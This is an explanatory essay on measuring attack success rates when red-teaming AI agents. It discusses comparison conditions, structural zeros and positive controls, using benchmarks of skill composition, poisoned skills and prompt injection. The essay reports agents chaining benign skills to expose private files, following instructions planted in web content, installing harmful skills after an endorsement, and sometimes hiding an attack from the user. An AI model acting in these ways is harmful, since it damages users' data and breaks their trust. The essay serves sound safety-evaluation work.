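# Measuring attack success rate in agent red-teaming: baselines, single-skill controls, and paired isolated and composed conditions

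## Attack success rates and why they need comparison conditions

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test trials in which an AI system produced a harmful outcome that the testers had defined. The figure comes from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. Red-teamers traditionally looked for examples of weaknesses and ways to exploit them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how red-teamers increasingly also report percentages, which they use to claim that one system is safer than another or that a new attack works better than an old one.

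Many of the systems under test are now agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read files, run programs and call web services. The model that drives an agent in a given test is its backend. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do one kind of task. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes skills as usually consisting of a text manifest that explains their purpose and optional code files, and says users download them from registries such as ClawHub. All of an agent's skills operate in one session unless the surrounding software keeps them apart. An agent with one skill that reads files and another that sends data over the network can therefore pass the output of the first to the second.

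An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often an agent with several skills does harm. It does not show whether the harm required the combination of skills or would have happened with only one of them, or with none.

### Computing the rate

A case is one test scenario, made up of a request to the agent and the files and accounts it will find. A trial is one run of the agent on a case. Testers usually run each case several times because the same backend can act differently on the same request. A condition is one version of the experiment, defined by which skills, request and context the agent receives. The agent has all the skills under study in a composed condition and only one of them in an isolated condition.

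With $C$ cases and $m$ trials per case, the rate in one condition is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}} = \frac{1}{Cm}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{t=1}^{m} Y_{c,t}$$

where $Y_{c,t}$ equals 1 if the harmful outcome occurred in trial $t$ of case $c$, and 0 if it did not. The hat over ASR marks the number as an estimate. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, use this formula for SCR-Bench, their set of sandboxed tests of skill combinations. They give a trial a 1 only if something in the mock environment actually changed. An agent that merely loads a skill, or writes about a risky action without taking it, scores 0.

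Suppose skill A lists the files in a user's folders and skill B changes the permissions on a file. The user asks the agent to get a project folder ready for a colleague. The folder contains a private file, and the harmful outcome is that this file becomes readable by everyone. The testers write 20 cases, with different folders and wordings, and run each one five times with both skills installed. The private file ends up public in 30 of the 100 trials, so the ASR is 30/(20 × 5), or 30%. The same figure could come from six cases that failed on every run or from occasional failures across all 20 cases.

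### What the 30% leaves open

The damage may have required both skills, with skill A finding the private file and skill B exposing it, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

Skill B may be enough on its own. If the request mentions the private file, or the agent can come across it without skill A, an agent with only skill B could have made the same change.

The request alone may be enough for an attack to count as successful. Many agents can run commands or edit files without any installed skills, so a request that leans towards opening up access might result in a public file.

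The added text could also be the cause. Installing two skills adds two manifests to the model's context, and these contain instructions, often written in a confident tone. Perhaps any two skills with manifests of that length and tone would have made the agent act more boldly, even two unrelated to files.

Chance also affects the measured rate. If the 100 trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 30% would run from about 22% to 40%. That width matters when comparing two rates. If the agent with skill B alone had exposed the file in 25 of 100 trials, the five-point gap could easily have come from ordinary variation between runs.

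The table gives invented rates that would fit each explanation if it fully accounted for the results. The row for added text assumes that one skill's manifest is too short to affect the rate.

| What produced the harm | No skills | Skill B alone | Two unrelated skills | Skills A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The combination of A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Skill B | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| The request | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
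| The added text | 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

The testers have measured only the right-hand column, which is the same in every row. More trials of the composed condition would narrow the interval around 30% but would not help show which account is correct. Real cases can also combine these accounts. For example, skill B alone might expose the file in 10% of trials, and adding skill A might raise that to 30%, so only part of the 30% would be due to the combination.

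### Two meanings of "benign in isolation"

Work on skill combinations generally starts from skills that are harmless on their own. Two different kinds of evidence can support the claim that a skill is harmless. Someone may have inspected the skill, by reading it or using a scanner, and found no problem, or may have run the agent with only that skill and observed no harm.

Wang and colleagues call a skill "individually safe" if it passes inspection by their scanner. The scanner searches the skill's manifest and code for signs of eight capabilities, including reading files, sending data out over the network and starting other programs. It flags a skill whose capabilities complete any of ten forbidden patterns, such as file reading together with outbound network access. Of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, 651 passed. Passing means only that the scanner found none of these patterns; the skill could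 still be malicious, or vulnerable in some way that the patterns miss. The researchers also distinguish a "structural candidate", a pair of skills that jointly completes a pattern, from an agent that actually issues tool calls towards the forbidden goal. Whether a pair is a structural candidate depends only on the skills' files, while the agent's tool calls also depend on the backend, the request and the software around the agent.

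*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) applies inspection to subtasks instead of skills. A language model split ordinary-sounding business requests into three subtasks each. In 10 of 14 scenarios (71%), the plan as a whole violated company policy even though six families of safety classifiers had passed every subtask. "Benign" here means that a classifier passed the subtask, and an attack counted as successful only if every subtask passed. The result is good evidence that checks on single subtasks miss violations at the level of the plan, but it doesn't provide a rate of harm for the subtasks on their own to subtract from the 71%.

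A baseline for an ASR is a rate measured on the same outcome in a comparison condition, so it has to come from running the agent with the skill installed, not from scanning the skill's files. In the file example, skill B might pass a scan because changing permissions is its declared job, and still lead the agent to expose the private file in 30 of 100 trials with no other skill installed. A scanner may also flag a skill that no agent ever misuses. A clean scan therefore doesn't justify writing "0%" in the isolated column, because it doesn't measure the agent's behaviour. Xie and colleagues do run the agent with single skills, so their composed rates can be compared with a baseline.

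### Secure parts, insecure whole

The finding that safe components can form an unsafe system predates agent red-teaming by decades. In the 1980s, researchers working on computers for classified information relied on a property called noninterference, which means that the actions of users with a high clearance do not affect the outputs that users with a low clearance see. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting systems that each have this property can produce a system that lacks it.

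Anderson, in the chapter *Multilevel Security* of his textbook *Security Engineering*, gives an illustration small enough to work through. A device takes two secret inputs, $H_1$ and $H_2$, combines them and encrypts the result with a random pad $R$. Its public output is

$$L = H_1 \oplus H_2 \oplus R$$

where $\oplus$ is an operation on bits in which combining a value with itself cancels it out. The device also sends a copy of the pad to a second output, which is secret. Taken alone it is provably secure, because anyone who sees only $L$ sees noise. Now run a wire from the secret output back to the second input. $H_2$ becomes equal to $R$, the two copies of the pad cancel, and $L = H_1$. The secret is on the public line, and every component is still doing what its designers specified.

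Composition does not always fail like this. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition as long as there is no feedback, and McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes a property, restrictiveness, that holds for the whole whenever it holds for the parts. So the danger depends on how the parts connect. Tinto (1992) argued in *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, a report for the US National Computer Security Center, that designers should first state the system's policy and then derive each component's duties from it, since an arbitrary collection of components has no policy to check. Likewise, testers have to define the harmful outcome for the whole agent before the ASR for any single skill can mean much.

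Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, extended the argument to AI agents with a short proof. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be two capabilities and $f$ a forbidden one, and suppose the only rule is that whoever holds both $u_1$ and $u_2$ obtains $f$. An agent with only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ can never reach $f$, but two such agents can if they pool their capabilities. In the file example, $u_1$ is knowing where the private file is, $u_2$ is being able to change permissions, and $f$ is making the file public. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this phenomenon for decades as privilege escalation, and claims only the formal treatment for agents as new. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports failures in which three components are unsafe together even though each component and each pair is safe.

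A proof of this kind needs one example, and from one example no rate follows. Spera's theorem would be equally true if agents exposed the private file in every trial or in one trial out of a million. Wang and colleagues make the point themselves: they take the theorem as a reason to study sets of skills, and note that it does not predict how often real registries contain dangerous combinations or when an agent will act on one. In the theorem, holding both capabilities is sufficient. A real agent still has to take the steps. Xie and colleagues write the risk of a given path through several skills as a product,

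$$r = a \times q$$

where $a$ is the probability that the agent follows the path at all and $q$ is the probability that the path, once followed, ends in harm. An agent that chained skills A and B in 60% of trials and exposed the file in half of those would produce the 30% of the example. So would one that chained them in 30% of trials and exposed the file every time. The existence proof fixes neither factor.

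Spera also reports that 42.6% of the multi-tool task records in two public datasets contain conjunctive dependencies, meaning steps that need two or more capabilities at once. This figure measures how common that structure is, not how often it causes harm. Most such steps are presumably as harmless as Spera's own example, a flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check.

Single examples can still be useful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red-teaming serves as an existence proof, with no attempt at quantification. If a developer wants to know whether the agent can ever expose a private file, one trial in which it does so is enough, and no comparison condition is necessary. A comparison becomes necessary when the developer claims that combining skills caused the exposure.

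### The quantity behind the rate

That claim concerns more than the 100 trials that the testers ran. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand, and the number a study obtains the estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the distinction with an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on standard care. Saying that a larger share of the treated patients survived is a correct description of the trial. Saying that the treatment improves survival is an inference about patients outside it. Calling the treatment superior adds an evaluation, because it assumes that three-year survival is the right measure and that side effects or cost do not outweigh it.

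The comparison also has to use the same measure for both groups. If the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three for standard care, the comparison would be worthless, even if both numbers were accurate and the sample were larger.

For an ASR the estimand is a probability of attack success. Chouldechova and colleagues work it out for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but they hold that the reasoning applies to other red-teaming. The probability depends on what counts as success, on the range of attack goals from which the test cases are supposed to come, and on the conditions of the attack. Carried over to skills, the estimand for a condition $k$ is

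$$\alpha_k = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid \text{condition } k)$$

taken over all the cases that the testers want to speak about and over the backend's variation from run to run. The 30% is an estimate of $\alpha_{AB}$, the probability with both skills installed. To say that skill A mattered is to say that $\alpha_{AB}$ is larger than $\alpha_B$, the probability with skill B alone, and the testers have no estimate of $\alpha_B$.

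Attack success rates can depend heavily on the range of cases tested. In the work of Ahad and colleagues, the 71% rate is for requests phrased by a language model, while the rate for requests the researchers phrased themselves was 44%. These rates estimate different quantities, and a tester who used one for the composed condition and the other for the baseline would find a 27-point difference that had nothing to do with composition. Unequal numbers of attempts, or a judge that errs more often in one condition, can also create a false difference. In the file example, suppose the composed trials ask the agent to share the folder with the whole company, while the trials with skill B alone ask it to tidy up some permissions. Even if both rates were exact, the difference between them would not measure the effect of skill A.

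## The five conditions of a two-skill experiment

SCR-CapFlow is the part of SCR-Bench that most resembles the file example. Xie and colleagues, who published the benchmark in June 2026, built this part to study what they call capability flow, in which one skill finds a target and the agent passes it to a second skill, which acts on it. The other parts, SCR-TrustLift and SCR-AuthBlur, test whether an agent takes one skill's endorsement or advice as a reason to go ahead with something risky.

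SCR-CapFlow contains 150 cases. Each has a read-only discovery skill (skill A) and a skill that can make changes (skill B). The cases cover permissions and access control, reporting, device control, network settings, and scheduled tasks that keep running. All the files, services, and logs are mock versions in a sandbox, so a successful attack does no real damage.

The researchers ran each case five times in each of five conditions, on nine backends at their default settings. This gave 750 trials per backend in each condition and 33,750 trials in total.

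A trial counts as a success only if

$$\text{discover}(t)\ \wedge\ \text{side effect}(t)\ \wedge\ \text{uses discovered target}(t)$$

where $t$ is one concrete target, such as a particular file, and $\wedge$ means "and". Skill A has to find the target, skill B has to cause a logged change, and the change has to affect that same target. An agent that lists the private file and then opens access to a different file scores 0. Without the last requirement, the testers would also count trials in which the agent happened to use both skills but passed nothing from one to the other.

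### What each condition rules out

**Control.** A control condition should measure how often the harm occurs when the agent has neither skill, to test whether the request alone is enough to cause it. The case, mock environment, general tools and scoring stay the same as in the other conditions. In SCR-CapFlow, all nine backends scored 0% in the control condition.

Xie and colleagues never define the control condition for SCR-CapFlow, so it is unclear how much that zero rules out. Their control is an unrelated context in SCR-AuthBlur and an installation request without the endorsement in SCR-TrustLift. If the SCR-CapFlow control sent the usual request to an agent with no skills, the zero is evidence that the request alone does not cause the harm. If it sent an unrelated request, the zero shows only that the sandbox doesn't log an attack when none has happened.

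In the **A only** condition, the agent has the discovery skill, and everything else should match the control. This tests whether finding the target is enough for the attack to succeed. An agent that comes across the private file might change its permissions with an ordinary command, without skill B. The rate was again 0% on every backend, though the scoring rule partly guarantees this because it counts an attack as successful only if skill B acts.

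In the **B only** condition, the agent has the skill that can do the damage but not the one that finds the target. This condition tests the most plausible rival explanation, that skill B alone accounts for the successful attacks and skill A is incidental. Success rates ranged from 0.7% to 1.7%, or 92 successes in 6,750 trials when calculated from the published percentages. The composed conditions should be compared with this one because the only intended difference is the presence of skill A.

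**A and B with a neutral request.** The agent has both skills, and the request describes a legitimate task without telling the agent to build a harmful chain. This condition tests whether the agent connects the skills unprompted. If the attack success rate is high here and near zero in both isolated conditions, neither skill on its own accounts for the harm. The text of the extra manifest could still be a cause, but testing for that requires a condition with two unrelated skills, which SCR-CapFlow does not have.

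**A and B with an explicit request.** The skills, case and environment stay the same as in the neutral condition, but the request now includes an explicit instruction to use both skills, first to identify a target and then to carry out the action on it. This condition tests whether the chain can work at all, which matters most when the neutral rate is low.

### The explicit request as a positive control

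A positive control is a condition built so that the outcome should occur. Suppose an agent with both skills and a neutral request never exposes the private file. It may have detected the danger or failed to identify that the skills could be combined. But the mock permissions tool could also be broken, skill A might produce its list in a format that skill B cannot use, or the log might miss the change. Any of these would give a rate of 0%, but only some relate to safety. The positive control gives the agent explicit instructions. If the attack then succeeds, the chain works and the log records it.

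SCR-CapFlow's cases pass this check as a set. DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in 694 of 750 explicit trials (92.5%). Each case had five trials, so at least 139 of the 150 cases succeeded at least once. Broken cases can therefore explain very little of a low success rate on another backend.

The check is less informative about a particular backend that fails it. Opus 4.5 was explicitly told to use both skills and succeeded in only 0.7% of trials. It may have refused, or it may have been bad at using the two skills in sequence. A harmless version of the chain would distinguish these explanations, but none of the five conditions includes one. If Opus 4.5 could reliably find an outdated public file and adjust its permissions with the same two skills, its low rate on the harmful version would suggest that it refused.

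Explicit instructions raised the average attack success rate by only about two percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gained the most, from 30.0% to 41.9%, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7 each scored slightly lower with the explicit request than with the neutral one. Most agents that can be led into the chain may also follow it without explicit instructions, which would mean that ordinary tasks carry a real risk. Alternatively, the neutral request may already have hinted strongly at the chain, which would limit the finding to requests that lead the agent towards the harm.

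*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take the second reading seriously. It tested the same skill pairs in the same environment with four requests, ranging from a purely harmless task to an open description of the target behaviour. Success was low when the request contained only the harmless task, and generally rose as the request gave more guidance. A label such as "neutral" is therefore hard to interpret without the request's wording.

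### Results by backend

The table gives ASR in percent for the three conditions that include skill B, with backends ordered by their rate in the neutral composed condition. The control and A-only rates were zero on every backend.

| Backend | B only | A and B, neutral | A and B, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7 | 75.5 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6 | 48.1 | 47.2 |
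| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3 | 30.0 | 41.9 |
| GLM-5 | 0.7 | 26.4 | 30.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3 | 25.5 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 1.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

Xie and colleagues first report the average attack success rate, which rises from 1.4% with skill B alone to 33.6% with both skills and a neutral request. For DeepSeek-V4, the increase is 90 points, which is too large to be chance and clearly not explained by skill B alone. The increases for MiniMax-M2.7 and GPT-5.5 are also far too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

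For other backends the average is a poor guide. Three of the nine scored below 5% in the neutral condition, another three scored between 25% and 30%, and the remaining three ranged from 48.1% to 91.5%. The average also depends heavily on which models are included. Without DeepSeek-V4 and MiniMax-M2.7 it would have been 19.4%, and without GPT-5.4 and the two Opus models it would have been 49.5%. Nobody runs an agent on an equal mixture of nine models, so a company that uses one of them should look at that model's row. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026), a study of whether skills help agents with ordinary tasks, likewise reports results for three backends and never pools them.

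The two Opus models did no worse with both skills and a neutral request than with skill B alone. Opus 4.6 went from 1.7% to 1.3%, and Opus 4.5 from 1.2% to 0.0%. The explicit request raised Opus 4.6 to 4.1%, but Opus 4.5 stayed below its rate with skill B alone. That 1.2% rate represents only nine trials, which could have come from as few as two cases, so it is too little evidence to conclude that adding skill A made Opus 4.5 safer.

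Xie and colleagues take the lower rates on GPT-5.4 and the two Opus models as a sign that composition risk can still occur in more resistant models. That is a fair reading for GPT-5.4, whose rate rose from 1.2% to 4.4%, and perhaps for Opus 4.6 with the explicit request, but not for Opus 4.5, whose rate did not increase in either composed condition. A model with a low rate here can still be vulnerable to other kinds of composition. Opus 4.5, for example, installed the harmful skill in every endorsed trial of SCR-TrustLift.

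The table also does not show why the backends differ, because the final rate $r = a \times q$ combines how often an agent chains the skills ($a$) with how often the chain then ends in harm ($q$). Testers could measure $a$ by logging how often the agent passes a target from skill A to skill B, whether or not harm follows, but Xie and colleagues publish only the final rates. Those rates also combine all five areas of harm, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, GLM-5's rate was higher for permissions than for network settings.

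### What pairing holds fixed

An isolated trial and a composed trial form a pair when they use the same case and differ only in the skills installed. This is a form of ablation, in which researchers remove one component of a system and run the test again. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains, the comparison no longer isolates the component's effect if the researchers also change the model, prompt, tasks, token budget, software version or scoring.

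In a two-skill experiment, testers should keep the following the same:

- **Case.** Some cases are easier than others. If the private file sits in plain view in the composed trials but deep in a subfolder in the isolated ones, an agent with only skill B will miss it more often, whatever skill A contributes.
- **Request.** If each condition has its own wording, the testers are comparing requests as well as skills.
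- **Tools.** An agent that can run commands in the composed condition must be able to run them in the isolated condition too. Otherwise the isolated rate may be low because the agent cannot do anything much.
- **Permissions.** The account that the agent uses should have the same access rights throughout.
- **Environment.** Every trial needs to start from the same state. If the file is still public from the previous trial, the agent cannot make it public again, and the log will show no change.
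- **Scoring.** The same outcome has to count as harm in every condition.

Testers must decide how to handle permissions, because installing a skill can also give an agent new access. If skill A comes with the right to read the whole disk, removing the skill may also remove that right. Testers should let access change with the skill if they want to measure what happens when a user installs it, but grant the same access in both conditions if they want to measure whether the skill's instructions make the agent misbehave. These are different estimands, and a report needs to state which one its rate estimates.

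However careful the testers are, adding or removing a skill changes other things too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that deleting a skill removes its guidance but also shortens the prompt, which could account for part of the result. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), a technical report on the software that surrounds an agent's model, uses a neutral control that replaces instructions with symbols unrelated to the task. Before every request to the agent, the researchers checked that the full prompt had exactly as many tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) as the original. This controls for length but not for the tone or content of a real manifest.

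Testers can also leave a skill installed and tell the agent not to use it. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026), a study of what an agent's behaviour reveals about its skills, kept the task instruction unchanged, forbade the agent to open any installed skill, and counted any access as a failure of the condition. It also printed the control prompt in full because the wording affects the validity of the comparison. In a security test, however, a strict prohibition may make the agent more cautious in general, which would lower the isolated rate and make the combination look more dangerous than it is. Uninstalling the skill avoids this problem.

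Pairing also matters for the analysis, because overall success rates alone don't show how often two methods disagree. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) compares two methods for deciding when an agent should reuse a skill, both on the same 160 test situations. It reports that both methods led to success in 136 situations, neither did in 13, one alone did in 10, and the other alone did in 1.

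The published results for SCR-CapFlow are overall rates of this kind. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 13 trials with skill B alone and in 10 with both skills and a neutral request. If the successes in both conditions came from the same few cases, skill B is probably dangerous in those cases with or without skill A. If they came from different cases, skill A may be changing what the agent does even though the overall rate barely changes. Results for each case would distinguish these two possibilities.

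### Whether the requests matched

The published paper does not establish whether SCR-CapFlow met the requirement to keep the request the same. Xie and colleagues describe the neutral and explicit requests in general terms and refer readers to the appendix for prompts, but the appendix does not give the wording of the request for any condition. The explicit request mentions both skills, so it must differ from whatever the agent received with skill B alone. Readers cannot tell from the paper whether the neutral request also differs. Anyone who relies on the comparison should look for the wording in the benchmark's public repository.

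The answer could affect the main result considerably. If the request in the isolated condition gave an agent with only skill B less reason to look for a target, the request would account for part of the difference between 1.4% and 33.6%. If the wording was identical, the difference would be much stronger evidence that adding skill A caused the harm. Until someone checks, the safest description of the 33.6% is the average rate for agents that had both skills and a request the researchers considered neutral.

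### Results since June 2026

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of SCR-CapFlow and no published results for its five conditions on newer models. The findings therefore apply to the nine models in the table. Extending them to later models would be risky, even for models from the same developer, because GPT-5.5 scored 48.1% in the neutral condition and GPT-5.4 only 4.4%.

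Later work supports the finding that backends differ. Zhou and colleagues tested five backends, some of them newer, and found consistent differences across eight kinds of harm. In some of their results, the headings "Skill A" and "Skill B" indicate which skill the researchers had edited to make the attack more effective. The agent had both skills in every trial, so these are not isolated conditions, though a reader could easily mistake them for that.

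*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher attack success rates for composed skills. The researchers searched 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's security review and identified 612 dangerous chains. Attacks on these chains succeeded 79.2% of the time on average across nine combinations of agent software and model. With GLM-5.1 the rate was 85.6%, compared with 25.5% for the same model in SCR-CapFlow's neutral condition.

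The two figures for GLM-5.1 do not contradict each other. Li and colleagues used a search tool to select chains that were likely to work, and their attacker plants misleading content in places like web pages and public comments for the agent to read. SCR-CapFlow builds its cases around a fixed pair of skill types, and its neutral condition relies on a legitimate-sounding request. A composed rate therefore depends on the cases and the kind of attack as well as the backend. A baseline for the 85.6% would have to come from single-skill runs on the chains that Li and colleagues tested.

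## What a baseline near zero can mean

Suppose the testers in the file example now run the missing condition. They give the agent skill B alone, with the same request and folders, and the private file becomes public in none of 100 trials. An agent can score 0% without ever making a careful decision, so this result alone doesn't show that the agent handles permissions carefully until it receives skill A, though that may be true.

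A low isolated rate has at least four possible causes, and each calls for a different test.

| Cause | In the file example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome was impossible | The scorer counts only files that skill A has listed, and the agent does not have skill A | Make the file public by hand in the isolated condition and see whether the scorer records it |
| The agent never reached the decisive step | It never opened the folder that holds the private file | Log each stage of the trial |
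| The testers ran too few trials | The true rate is 2%, and 100 trials miss a rate that low about 13% of the time | Calculate the highest rate that is still compatible with zero successes |
| The agent recognised the harm and declined | It found the file, noted that it was private and left it alone | Look for a refusal in the log, and check that the agent can do a harmless version of the task |

Only the last row is evidence of caution. The same baseline can also have more than one cause, for instance if the agent overlooks the file in 70 trials and declines in the other 30.

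### Zeros built into the scoring rule

A structural zero is a success rate of zero that results from how the testers defined success or what the agent could access, regardless of the model's behavior. In SCR-CapFlow, a trial succeeds only if skill B acts on a target that skill A discovered, so two of the five conditions produce structural zeros. The agent has no skill B in the A-only condition and presumably has neither skill in the control condition.

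If an agent with only skill A makes the private file public with an ordinary command, the file is as exposed as it would be after a successful attack, but the trial scores 0 under Xie and colleagues' rule. A reckless model and a cautious one would therefore both get 0% in this condition. All nine backends scored 0%, including DeepSeek-V4, which completed the chain in more than 90% of trials once it had both skills.

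A defender of the benchmark could reply that these zeros are supposed to be automatic, because showing that the harm needs both skills means showing that neither is enough alone. To prove that a safe needs two keys, you would try each key separately, and nobody would object that one key could never have worked.

The reply is correct about the linked chain, in which skill B acts on something that skill A found. Without skill A there is nothing to pass on, so the rate is zero by definition. The zeros therefore add almost nothing to the composed result. Xie and colleagues ran 13,500 trials in the control and A-only conditions, which confirmed that the scorer raises no false alarms there, but the results were otherwise predictable in advance.

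The reply is weaker if "harm" means what it would mean to the user, that a private file is now public. Xie and colleagues describe risk as "nearly absent" under isolated conditions, but for the A-only condition they measured only the risk of the linked chain. If DeepSeek-V4 with skill A alone had exposed files by other means in 20% of trials, the published rate would still be 0%, and the part of its 91.5% rate that depends on combining the skills would be closer to 70 percentage points than to 90.

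SCR-TrustLift has a more informative control. The agent receives a request to install a harmful skill without an endorsement from another skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview installed the skill in 22 of 401 control trials (5.5%), which shows that an attack could succeed in this condition and that the scorer could record it. Each trial consists of one installation decision, so the agent always reached the decisive step. The other four backends never installed the skill without the endorsement. Their zeros are therefore good evidence of how they respond to the bare request, and Opus 4.5's rise from zero to 401 of 401 after an endorsement is a real change in behaviour.

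### How skill B alone could score at all

Under a literal reading of the SCR-CapFlow rule, skill B alone should also score exactly zero, because the agent has no skill A with which to discover anything. Yet the nine backends had a total of 92 successes with skill B alone, which Xie and colleagues do not explain.

The scorer may count a target as discovered however the agent finds it. An agent could then find the private file with its general tools and change it with skill B. If so, the B-only rate measures real behaviour and is the most useful baseline in the experiment. Alternatively, the scorer may have applied a looser rule in this condition and counted any change skill B made to a sensitive file. Scoring errors are a third possible explanation, but errors unrelated to skill B are unlikely because they should also have appeared in some of the 13,500 trials without it.

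In the B-only condition, the published percentages correspond to between 5 and 13 successes per backend, out of 750 trials. That is no more variation than chance would produce if all nine backends shared a single rate. With both skills and the neutral request, the same backends' success rates ranged from 0% to 91.5%. If the B-only successes came from models choosing risky actions, DeepSeek-V4 should have had many more than Opus 4.5, but it had 11 and Opus 4.5 had 9.

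Two or three unusual cases would fit this pattern better. Each backend ran every case five times, so a case that always succeeds, perhaps because the request names the target, adds five successes to every backend's count. The benchmark's scoring code and the results for each case would show whether this happened. If it did, the 1.4% average comes mostly from a few cases and is poor evidence of how cautiously any of the nine models uses skill B.

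### Checking that the outcome is possible

Testers can detect a structural zero before running any trials by setting up the isolated condition, carrying out the harmful action themselves and running the scorer. If they make the private file public and the scorer still returns 0, no agent could have scored above 0 in that condition.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to score the final state of the environment. *SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks hidden inside poisoned skills, required every scorer to check only whether the harmful end state existed, regardless of how the agent had reached it. One such scorer would work unchanged in all five conditions of a two-skill experiment. Testers who want to study the mechanism could also report the linked-chain rate for the composed conditions.

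The environment can also make success impossible. An attack that steals a login key will always fail in a sandbox that contains no key, so Ning and colleagues added the files, settings and mock web services that each attack needed. They ran two agents on every candidate attack, and a third agent reviewed the recordings for unreachable goals and incorrect scoring. The review removed 30% of the candidates. Almost half of the rejected attacks had an unconvincing cover story, but 32% had faults such as a sandbox that would not build, and 9% had malicious content in places where agents would not read it. Without the review, many of these attacks would have entered the benchmark, failed, and lowered every model's ASR.

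A strict success criterion can also push a rate close to zero without making success impossible. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public red-teaming competition in which one judge checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and another checked its visible reply, for instance whether it concealed the attack from the user. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts. For Opus 4.5, about 24% of those actions also passed the reply check, so a rate that requires both is roughly a quarter of the harmful-action rate. The combined rate can exclude cases where the agent did harm, such as exposing a file, but told the user.

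### Agents that never reach the decisive step

An attack that could succeed can still fail because the agent never encounters it. SkillHarm measures this directly, with 879 attacks that use 71 skills. In a fixed attack, the poisoned skill does its damage during the task the agent loads it for. In a self-mutating attack, a first task quietly alters the skill's files, and the damage comes when the agent uses the skill in a later task.

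For each of eight combinations of model and agent software, Ning and colleagues report the ordinary ASR, a conditional ASR that counts only the trials in which the agent opened, read or ran the poisoned file, and how often the agent explicitly refused. A language model judged from transcripts whether the agent had engaged with the file or explicitly refused, and its judgements closely matched a human annotator's on a sample of 50.

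Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, had an ASR of 9.4% on the self-mutating attacks, but 41.5% among trials in which it engaged with the poisoned file. It therefore engaged with the file in less than a quarter of trials, and most of the failed attacks failed because it didn't. On the fixed attacks, its ASR was almost three times as high, at 27.4%, but the conditional rate was nearly the same, at 41.3%. The ASR was higher because the model engaged with the file more often.

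Kimi K2.6 is an even clearer case. It did not refuse a single self-mutating attack, yet about two thirds of those attacks failed.

The conditional rate has its own weakness, because the trials in which an agent opens a file are not a random selection. Agents may open the poisoned file mainly when the skill suits the task, which may also be when the attack blends in best. An agent may also avoid a file because something about it looks wrong. Ning and colleagues count a refusal only if the agent states it in its reasoning or output, so silent avoidance is hard to tell apart from never having come across the file. The 41.5% therefore does not predict how often the attack would succeed if Opus 4.7 opened the file every time. To measure that, testers would need tasks that the agent cannot complete without opening the file.

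SkillHarm studies deliberately poisoned skills one at a time, so it provides no baseline for combinations of benign skills. But a low success rate with benign skills can also result from agents rarely using them. Xie and colleagues do not report how often agents in the B-only condition used skill B. If agents used it in a tenth of the trials, the 1.4% would correspond to a success rate of about 14% in those trials.

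### Inability and refusal

An agent may also start to follow the attacker's instructions but fail to complete them. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests web-browsing agents on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. A user asks for something simple, such as adding a comment to a post, and an attacker has planted instructions in a post or comment that the agent will read.

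Evtimov and colleagues scored each of the 84 tasks in two ways. A language model judged whether the planted instructions had diverted the agent from the user's task, and a fixed rule checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved by the end. Depending on the model and the software around it, agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 16–86% of tasks but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0–17%. The researchers had verified that every goal was achievable, so the low completion rates were not caused by impossible goals.

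Two very different set-ups scored 0%. The table compares them with OpenAI's o1, which had the highest completion rate. All figures are percentages of tasks.

| Set-up | Diverted by the attacker | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, tool-calling software | 53.6 | 0.0 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o, with a warning in its instructions | 16.7 | 0.0 | 86.9 |
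| o1, tool-calling software | 85.7 | 16.7 | 70.2 |

GPT-4o usually ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. GPT-4o-mini followed the attacker in more than half of the tasks but never achieved the attacker's goal, and it also failed most of the user's easy tasks. It completed 75% of the user's tasks with different software, so its 0% ASR reflects the original set-up more than how the model responds to attackers. A report that gave only the final ASR would rank the two models as equally safe.

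Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand in a version without the warning and found that the agent often became confused and clicked on irrelevant parts of the page, even while its reasoning showed that it was trying to do what the attacker wanted. They call this "security through incompetence". This protection disappears as models improve, and o1 is already an example, since it was diverted most often and did the most damage.

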